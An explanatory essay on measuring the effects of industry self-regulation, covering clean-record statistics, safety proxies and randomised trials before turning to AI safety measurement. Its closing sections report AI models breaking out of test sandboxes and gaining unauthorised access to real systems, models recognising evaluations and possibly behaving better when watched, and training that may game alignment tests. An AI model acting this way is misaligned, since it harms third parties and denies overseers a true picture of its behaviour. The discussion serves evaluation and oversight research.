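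If evaluators wait longer, they have more accidents to count, but more things besides the programme will have changed. Over 24 years, plants close, companies merge and governments rewrite the law. It is usually better to observe more plants for a shorter time, provided the programme has had time to work.

### What does a clean record show?

A small programme may have no accidents. If accidents happen at a rate of r per plant-year, the chance of seeing none in n plant-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So when no accidents have occurred, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

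If 100 chemical plants go a year without a serious accident, the upper limit on their accident rate is 3 per 100 plant-years, almost twice the rate among Responsible Care's members. A group of 100 plants with the members' rate would have a one in five chance of a year without a serious accident. After three such years, the upper limit falls to 1 per 100 plant-years, and the record is much stronger evidence of a lower rate, because plants with the members' rate would achieve it less than 1% of the time.

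For catastrophes, even a long clean record is weak evidence. An industry that runs 100 reactors for ten years without a meltdown has 1,000 reactor-years of experience, so the upper limit on the rate is 3 meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, that would mean a meltdown every three or four years. The true rate may be far lower than this limit, but we can't tell from the clean decade alone.

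The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded any event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that when nobody in a city reports a burglary, this is much better evidence that none occurred if 99% of residents answered the question than if 10% did. A missing accident report, like a missing entry in the Toxics Release Inventory, therefore cannot be counted as zero.

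### Counting something more common

Researchers can count more events by using a proxy for accidents, such as near misses or emergency shutdowns. If the proxy is ten times as common as accidents, detecting the same percentage fall takes about a tenth as many plant-years.

The gain is useful only if changes in the proxy predict changes in the harm. It isn't enough that plants with many emergency shutdowns tend to be dangerous, because a plant can reduce its shutdowns in different ways. Buying better pumps would also make a serious accident less likely, but letting the reactor run hotter before the automatic system shuts it down would increase the danger.

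To test a proxy, researchers can check whether firms that improve on it go on to have less of the harm itself. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to the rate of recordable injuries, the same kind of measure that the American Chemistry Council uses to show that its members have become safer. The rate counts injuries that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, so a cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death.

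Hallowell and colleagues analyzed 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies and found no association between changes in the total recordable incident rate and deaths. They also found that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random. To estimate a rate of 1.00 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or roughly 150,000 people working for a year.

Hallowell and colleagues conclude that minor injuries and deaths have different causes. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that a fall in minor injuries means fewer deaths, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Deaths are rare, so ten companies may have too few to reveal a moderate association. Chemical plants may also differ from building sites. The council's industry-wide injury rate covers many more hours than one company's, so chance affects it less, but the extra hours don't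 make minor injuries a better guide to explosions.

There have been too few nuclear meltdowns to run the test at all. Engineers instead use models to estimate how much an event raises the risk of damage to the reactor core, but this doesn't always work either. Riti (2026) points out in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the NRC could not link one of its indicators, emergency shutdowns with complications, to changes in the estimated frequency of core damage. The NRC therefore set the indicator's threshold by looking for plants that were unusual for the industry. Riti was writing for the industry's lobby group, which wants the NRC to drop the indicator, but the criticism is fair because an unusual plant isn't necessarily dangerous.

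### When regulators judge plants by the proxy

A proxy that once tracked the harm can stop doing so when firms have a reason to improve the number itself. Pate warned in his letter to the NRC that if it judged plants by their scrams, an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. He compared this to a regulator pressing a pilot to take off. Of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often with a suggestion that the plant should have fewer.

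Pate added that operators had been slow to shut down reactors by hand in several events since early 1988, but he conceded that he could not directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure. INPO had an interest here, because it had developed its indicators for utilities' own use and wanted the NRC to stop using such figures to pressure them. Taylor, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, replied that Pate's examples did not show widespread misuse.

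The argument was still going on a decade later, in May 2000, when a commissioner quoted by the NRC (2000) doubted that counting manual shutdowns would deter operators from shutting down reactors, and noted that the utilities disagreed about it. The NRC then tested a replacement indicator at a group of plants for six months. It kept the old indicator because, according to its *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002), the replacement would probably have missed 13 of the industry's 92 scrams in 2000 and would not have removed the supposed incentive to delay a shutdown.

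The danger Pate described is plausible, but none of this shows that it happened. Control-room records would give better evidence. Researchers could measure how long operators waited to shut down a reactor after conditions required it, and test whether the wait grew once the NRC began publishing the counts.

### Better reporting or worse safety?

Counts of near misses have the same weakness as self-reported emissions: a programme that improves reporting can raise the count while making plants safer.

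Researchers can look for this by pairing the reports with events that are hard to hide. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) does this for French reactors, whose managers must report significant safety events to the regulator. French law also requires a local commission to monitor each nuclear site and inform the public. The commissions' budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year.

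A commission might get more money because its plant seems dangerous, so Bizet and colleagues used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts as an instrument for funding. A government that collects more than it expected tends to give its commission more, for reasons that should have nothing to do with the reactor.

Bizet and colleagues estimated that an extra €1,000 led each reactor to report 0.13 more events a year, about 1% of the average of 12.9. But automatic shutdowns, which a plant can't hide because its electricity output stops, did not change significantly. Neither did the output lost to unplanned stops and overlong maintenance. Unplanned uses of backup safety systems, which are also hard to hide, fell. They conclude that the money improved reporting and that the reactors had not become less safe.

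The comparison is more convincing than the estimate. The rise in reports was significant only at the 10% level when Bizet and colleagues compared each reactor with its own past, and the estimate was slightly negative without the instrument. A conference abstract by Bizet on the same subject reports the opposite, that larger budgets led to significantly fewer reported events. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque's *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version with records going back to 1978, again found better reporting and little or no direct effect on safety.

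### What happened when utilities sold their reactors?

Even when a proxy is hard to hide, there may be too few events for a stable estimate. Researchers had this problem when they studied the sale of about half of America's reactors to independent power companies around 2001. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The sales were a change in ownership rather than self-regulation, and INPO members ran both the sold and unsold reactors, but an evaluation of self-regulation could use the same design.

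Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers were exposed to less radiation. Safety improved even though Davis and Wolfram found that output rose at these reactors, which might have been expected to bring more incidents. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because every shutdown cost them profits.

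Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, though she found similar results with several versions of the analysis. She also points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that her measures rise and fall with it.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they regarded as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only pre-2008 data. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

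Leaving out two years also leaves less data, so the loss of significance does not by itself show that the sales had no effect. But a conclusion about a lasting change in management should not depend so heavily on two years. If the benefit took until 2008 to appear, it should have continued in later years, whereas it should have disappeared if those two years were luck.

Chance can easily produce a gap of this kind. The industry had 92 scrams in 2000. If two equally safe halves of the industry each averaged 46 a year, their counts would differ by ten or more in about one year out of three.

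Studies with too few events also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With only 2,000 plant-years in each group, a study of the programme that cuts chemical accidents by 25% has about a 19% chance of finding a significant reduction, and it will find one only if the estimated reduction is about 46% or more. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore think the programme is nearly twice as effective as it is, or more.

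Researchers can check for this kind of fragility by repeating the analysis, leaving out one year at a time and then one plant or company at a time. If the answer changes a lot, they should publish the whole range of estimates and the number of events they are based on.

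## Can parts of self-regulation be tested by randomised experiment?

Most of the difficulties so far arise because firms choose whether and when to join. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign this by lottery, so the selection bias is zero on average. The lottery also balances, on average, differences that nobody has recorded, such as older reactors or new managers.

Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, shows how badly a comparison without a lottery can mislead. Members of a voluntary safety programme run by the federal regulator OSHA have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but firms must have a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only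 those can join. Members will seem to have improved since they adopted the methods. Researchers could prevent this error by using a lottery to decide which firms adopt the methods, then following every firm in the draw and not only those that later qualify.

Even when a lottery decides which firms join a programme, accidents can be too rare to show an effect, firms can copy each other, and the programme can change how firms report. Chance can also leave the groups somewhat different, especially when they are small.

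An association can randomly choose which members it inspects, who audits them and when a new rule starts to apply to them. Membership itself is harder to randomise because firms can refuse to join.

### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement by drawing lots among 473 plants, mostly textile factories. The 240 control plants kept the usual system. At the other 233 plants:

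- the researchers assigned the auditor at random,
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (control plants paid about 24,000, usually too little for a proper audit),
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements,
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced measurements at a sample of control plants. The study's estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limits:

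| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 67% | 62% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by 5 under the new one. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems that year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

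About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Air pollution hardly changed.

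The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings just above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A few control plants with extreme readings strongly influence the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

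The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses.

### Buyers who enforce a safety law

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The government then required garment factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but did little to enforce the rule. Twenty-nine clothing buyers, including Walmart and Gap, enforced it on their suppliers through the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. A factory that did not cooperate could lose all 29 customers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five years.

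In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau randomised when 84 factories entered the Alliance's committee programme. Forty-one started at once, with two days of training, a compulsory action plan and six months of close monitoring. The other 43 joined after the study. The Alliance introduced all its programmes in stages, so the waiting factories had no reason to think they were a control group.

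After three or four months, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Boudreau used three measures of safety, which differ in how much a more active committee might change what gets reported. The measure least affected by reporting was an index based largely on the researchers' own checks, such as whether machines had guards. It was 0.16 standard deviations higher in the programme (interval 0.03 to 0.28). Visits to factory clinics were about 15% lower, but significant only at the 10% level. Officially recorded injuries were about 25% higher, but the increase was not significant and came from minor injuries. Researchers who relied on the injury registers alone might have concluded that the committees did harm.

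The Alliance's own records would have misled in the other direction. The researchers found that the committees at 13 of 36 factories in the programme had never done a risk assessment, but the Alliance had recorded one at all 13. It mattered that the researchers visited both groups themselves, because close monitoring with a penalty for failure could easily change how truthfully factories report. Boudreau discusses this risk in the *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* (2024).

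A few months after the close monitoring ended, the committees were still more compliant, but the safety advantage had halved to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. With only 80 factories left in the study, the decline could be real or due to chance. The programme also raised compliance much more at well-managed factories (0.36 standard deviations) than at badly managed ones (0.08).

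### Inspections drawn by lot

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The benefit lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or closed firms. They counted compensation claims rather than logged injuries because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

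Although the regulator drew firms by lottery, the study is not fully a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not have the list used for the draw and could not identify the firms that were not drawn. Instead, they matched the inspected firms with others of similar size in the same industry and region. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor, in a review, classes the study as "nonexperimental" and rates its evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. An association could avoid this problem by saving the full list before each draw. The same team later ran a randomised trial of a federal programme that inspects the most hazardous workplaces, which Arnold Ventures describes in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*.

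### How far do the results apply to an industry body?

None of the three experiments tested rules that an industry had written for itself:

| Experiment | Who made the rule | Who enforced it | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Government | State regulator, using private auditors | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor |
| Boudreau | Government | Private buyers | When enforcement began |
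| Levine and colleagues | Government | Government inspectors | Which firms had an inspection |

The finding about auditors' accuracy probably applies best to self-regulation. Duflo and colleagues point out that firms also choose and pay the auditors who certify them to ISO 14001, the standard behind one of Responsible Care's two certificates. An association could instead pay auditors from members' dues and assign them at random. It is much less certain that pollution would then fall, because the plants in Gujarat feared a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An association's strongest penalty is usually expulsion, and the chemical industry's association had never expelled a member when King and Lenox studied it.

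Boudreau's trial is the closest to self-regulation, since private companies did the enforcing. But the Alliance was policing suppliers that needed its orders, whereas a trade association may be slower to punish the companies that fund it.

The Californian inspectors enforced the law, so their results are a poor guide to what an industry's own inspectors could achieve. The study also measured only the effect of a visit, not the effect of knowing that one might come.

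### Inviting firms at random

An association that wants to test the effect of membership itself can randomly choose which outside firms to invite or offer a subsidy to join. This is called an encouragement design, and it creates the kind of instrument that researchers otherwise have to search for. Comparing all invited firms with all uninvited firms, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls an intention-to-treat analysis, gives the effect of the invitation. Researchers then scale up this estimate to get the effect of membership, as with any other instrument.

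The estimate covers every member recruited in the trial if the association turns away uninvited firms until the trial ends. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) calls this a single-consent design. Suppose 40 of 100 invited firms join, and none of the 100 uninvited firms can. If average emissions are 96 for the invited firms and 100 for the uninvited firms, the effect is −4 / 0.40 = −10. This is the average effect on all 40 members because nobody joined without an invitation.

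Encouragement designs need a lot of data. If membership cuts accidents by 25% but only 40% of invited firms join, accidents in the invited group fall by 10%, and detecting that takes nearly seven times as many plant-years as detecting a 25% fall. More firms would join if the subsidy were larger, but it should pay for something that only members need, such as the certification audit. If firms could spend it on new valves, the money itself might prevent accidents.

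### Letting firms in by random order

Even if a rule will eventually apply to every member, the association can draw lots to decide the order in which they adopt it. Suppose 120 members adopt it in three groups of 40, a year apart. In the first year, researchers can compare the 40 firms that have adopted the rule with the 80 still waiting. In the second year, they can compare 80 adopters with the remaining 40. After that nobody is waiting, so the trial cannot detect a benefit that takes more than two years to appear.

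The American Chemistry Council could have set companies' deadlines by lottery when it introduced certification. This would have made it harder for the best-prepared companies to choose to go first. Researchers would still have learned almost nothing about serious accidents, because member plants had only about four a year in total. They could have learned more by sending inspectors with a safety checklist to both certified plants and plants still waiting for certification, as Boudreau did.

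Waiting firms may also change their behaviour because they know their turn is coming. The programme will look less effective than it is if they prepare early, and more effective if they postpone improvements they would otherwise have made. Boudreau's waiting factories improved during the study, perhaps because their managers knew they would have to take part later, though safety may have been improving anyway.

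### What would a trade association have to agree to?

The association would have to give researchers a complete list of eligible firms, let them assign the firms to two groups at random, and make no exceptions for powerful members. It would also have to keep its other rules unchanged during the trial, or at least change them for both groups at the same time.

Researchers would need to measure the outcome in the same way at every randomised firm, including those that refuse the programme or drop out. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at those plants too. Firms that get nothing from a trial have little reason to let inspectors in, so the association might have to make access a condition of membership.

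An industry body would also have to let researchers publish a result that embarrassed it. The Alliance helped to fund Boudreau's study but had no right to review or block the paper, and Boudreau registered the analysis plan in advance. These terms are a lot to ask of an industry body, given that the American Chemistry Council would not even share old membership records with researchers.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new audit system cost $1,300 per plant, including pollution-control equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. These figures rely on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs, but the benefits would have to be far smaller to fall below the cost.

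Members may object that it is unfair to make some workers wait for a protection others already have. This objection is weak if the association has too few inspectors to reach everyone at once, since some workers would have to wait anyway and a lottery favours nobody. It is much stronger if the association could protect everyone immediately and already has good evidence that the protection works. Researchers must also plan in advance for finding an immediate danger at a waiting plant, which they would have to report even though fixing it would make the two groups more alike.

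Firms in the two groups can also influence each other. In Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors became more accurate at control plants after engineers had rechecked their work elsewhere. In Bangladesh, 69% of the factories belonged to firms with several plants, and these firms may have passed lessons from one plant to another. Boudreau therefore chose only one factory at each shared site, and the Alliance kept the programme out of factories neighbouring those still waiting for it. Randomising by company rather than by plant would prevent more of this influence, but the sample would be smaller because there are fewer companies than plants.

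INPO has only 22 members. If their outage rates have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a programme would have to cut outages by about 36% for a trial with 11 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers can detect smaller effects by pairing similar companies and randomly choosing one from each pair to receive the programme. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) extends this approach to encouragement designs.

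With very few firms, even a perfect result may not be convincing. There are only 20 ways to split six firms into two groups of three. If all three firms in the programme did better than all three outside it, the result could still be luck, because chance alone would put the three best performers in the same group in 2 of the 20 draws, or 10% of the time. So no single comparison of six firms can be significant at the 5% level, which is a serious limit for an industry with as few leading companies as AI. An association could get more comparisons by holding a new draw every few months, but this works best if the effect of one round fades before the next, and in California the effect of a single inspection lasted at least five years.

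## What could count as a measure of AI safety performance?

A trial with six AI developers would also need an outcome that means the same thing at all six. Chemical companies report pounds of emissions and nuclear plants count emergency shutdowns, but AI developers have nothing comparable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check.

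The measures that do exist observe different things:

| What it observes | Who produces the data | How often | Comparable between companies? | Comparable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Companies write them, outside groups grade them | Once or twice a year | Roughly | Only if the criteria stay the same |
| Compliance with commitments | Outside researchers, mostly from public evidence | Irregularly | If the companies made the same promises | If the promises stay the same |
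| Results of model tests | Developers, sometimes outside testers | With each major model | Rarely, because the tests differ | Only if the test stays the same |
| Incidents | Journalists, companies, regulators | Continuously | Poorly, because use and detection differ | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Harm | Courts, hospitals, banks, police | No regular series | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

### Grading policies and promises

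The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts assigned the grades using public material and a voluntary survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points and a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

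These grades don't certify how safely a company's models behave in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more. King and Lenox found that chemical companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than was typical for their size and sector, but a similar index in 1990 would probably have favoured them because they had a safety code.

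The index is more useful for noticing when companies withdraw a policy. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode.

Changes in the grades are harder to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in about half a year, but reviewers who expect more as models become more powerful will mark down a company whose practices haven't changed. The evidence also varies between editions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition.

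*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose, for example about their training data. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before.

Some of that fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. If the other nine companies still averaged 50 and the four newcomers averaged 18, the overall average would be about 40 even though no company had become less transparent. The team could separate the effect of these changes from real changes in transparency by also scoring the same companies on the old indicators,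 much as EPA uses a fixed list of chemicals for its long-term comparisons.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team prepared the other six. A company that writes its own report can point out facts that the team might have missed. A company can also score high despite dangerous practices, as long as it discloses them.

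*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept eight promises, such as testing models before release. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), averaging 17%.

The study relied on what companies had made public, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores as badly as one that leaves them exposed. Scores like these can also reward a company for withdrawing promises it hasn't kept. If a company keeps five of its eight promises and then withdraws the other three, its compliance rises from 63% to 100%, although its behavior hasn't changed. Scorers can prevent this by continuing to use the original list.

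### Counting incidents

Incidents are closer to harm than policies are, but the number counted depends on which ones are noticed and reported. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories that people submit. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both depend largely on journalists, who cover famous companies more than obscure ones and seldom hear about an AI system that misbehaves inside its developer's own network.

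Some laws now require companies to report incidents themselves. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Office will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, so nobody will be able to use them to compare companies.

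The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Its definition is broader than California's and includes serious damage to property or the environment, so some events could count under the EU law but not under California's. Even a single definition can take years to settle. In its comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

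Neither law ties the reports to exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. This matters a great deal when use is growing quickly. In an invented example, a company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, sometimes break into computer systems they have no permission to use:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by agents | 10 million | 50 million |
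| Actual break-ins | 100 | 250 |
| Share the company detects | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded break-ins | 30 | 150 |
| Recorded break-ins per million hours | 3 | 3 |
| Actual break-ins per million hours | 10 | 5 |

The recorded count is five times as high in the second year, although the agents are half as likely to break in during any given hour. Dividing the count by hours removes the effect of growing use, but the recorded rate is still flat because the company has become better at detecting break-ins. The actual number of break-ins also matters, since there are now 250 victims instead of 100, but the actual rate is a better guide to whether a safety programme has changed how agents behave.

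The company could estimate the share of break-ins it detects by planting fake ones in its records. If its monitors catch 60 of 100 fake break-ins and record 150 real ones, it can estimate that about 250 real ones occurred. The true number will be higher if real break-ins are harder to spot than planted ones.

Detection can also get worse, which makes a company look safer than it is. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of monitoring for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they tracked the properties that make it possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

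Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the denominator matters. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. The search had missed some tests, and Anthropic found a fourth case when it checked those. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious.

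Three cases in 141,000 records is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, roughly 2,500 times lower. Both rates are correct, but the first is more informative because a useful denominator includes only occasions when an incident was possible. Just 9.2 million of the 481 million records showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further, so in most of the rest Claude probably had no chance to break into anything.

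All four cases also had the same cause. One outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake connected it to the real internet. The cases are therefore closer to one accident than to four. Standard formulas for confidence intervals assume independent incidents, so they would make the rate look more certain than it is.

Hours are also an imperfect unit of exposure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous versions. If agents did the same tasks 30% faster and made the same mistakes, incidents per hour would rise by 30%. Incidents per task would stay the same, but tasks tend to get longer as models improve. Companies could report both rates.

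Harm itself is even harder to count. Hospitals record injuries and banks record fraud, but neither usually knows whether AI played a part. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer may never find out that an AI system wrote the scammer's messages.

### Model tests and models that notice them

Developers can create thousands of dangerous situations in a test without hurting anyone, so tests supply most of the available figures on how models behave. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos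 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall that large, unless there were only a handful of scenarios. Smaller differences are much harder to distinguish from chance. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%, and distinguishing that reliably from 3.1% would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

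A test result also depends heavily on the setup. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. Each test gave Mythos 5 different opportunities to misbehave, so neither the 39% nor the 21% is its general rate of misbehaviour.

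Another problem is that models increasingly notice when they are in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

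This matters if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, like a factory that tidies up before an inspection. Let a be the share of scenarios in which it suspects one. Then

test result = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious.

In ordinary use, the model will presumably be suspicious less often, so the last rate matters more there. But with a at 96%, that rate has almost no influence on the test result. These combinations would all produce a result of 3.1%:

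| Rate when suspicious | Rate when not suspicious |
|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 29.5% |
| 1% | 53.5% |
| 0% | 77.5% |

The table is only an illustration, since the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests. The last row is an extreme case. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case the first row is right. But we can't tell from the 3.1% alone which row applies.

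Suspicion of being tested can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose a model leaves the sandbox in 40% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If the next version differs only in suspecting a test in 92% of scenarios instead of 2.5%, the measured rate of leaving the sandbox falls from 39% to about 3%. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, though nobody has shown how much.

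Testers can make scenarios harder to recognise as tests by giving the model realistic data and tools. Better still, they can compare test results with records of real use. If a model leaves its sandbox in 3% of tests and 3% of comparable real tasks, being tested probably has little effect on how often it does so.

Developers can also weaken a test by training on something like it. Cotra warns that when companies report results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Incidents provide a partial check on these results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

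### What outside reviewers can see

An outside evaluator with enough access can check figures that the public never sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, and its access varied widely. When it tested Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) could use the model and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report.

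Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and other matters. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, though it isn't itself a harm.

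Their access showed how much the public version of a risk report can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public version could not have known whether the factor was closer to 1.2 or 1.97.

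METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside review can also get a company to correct itself. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

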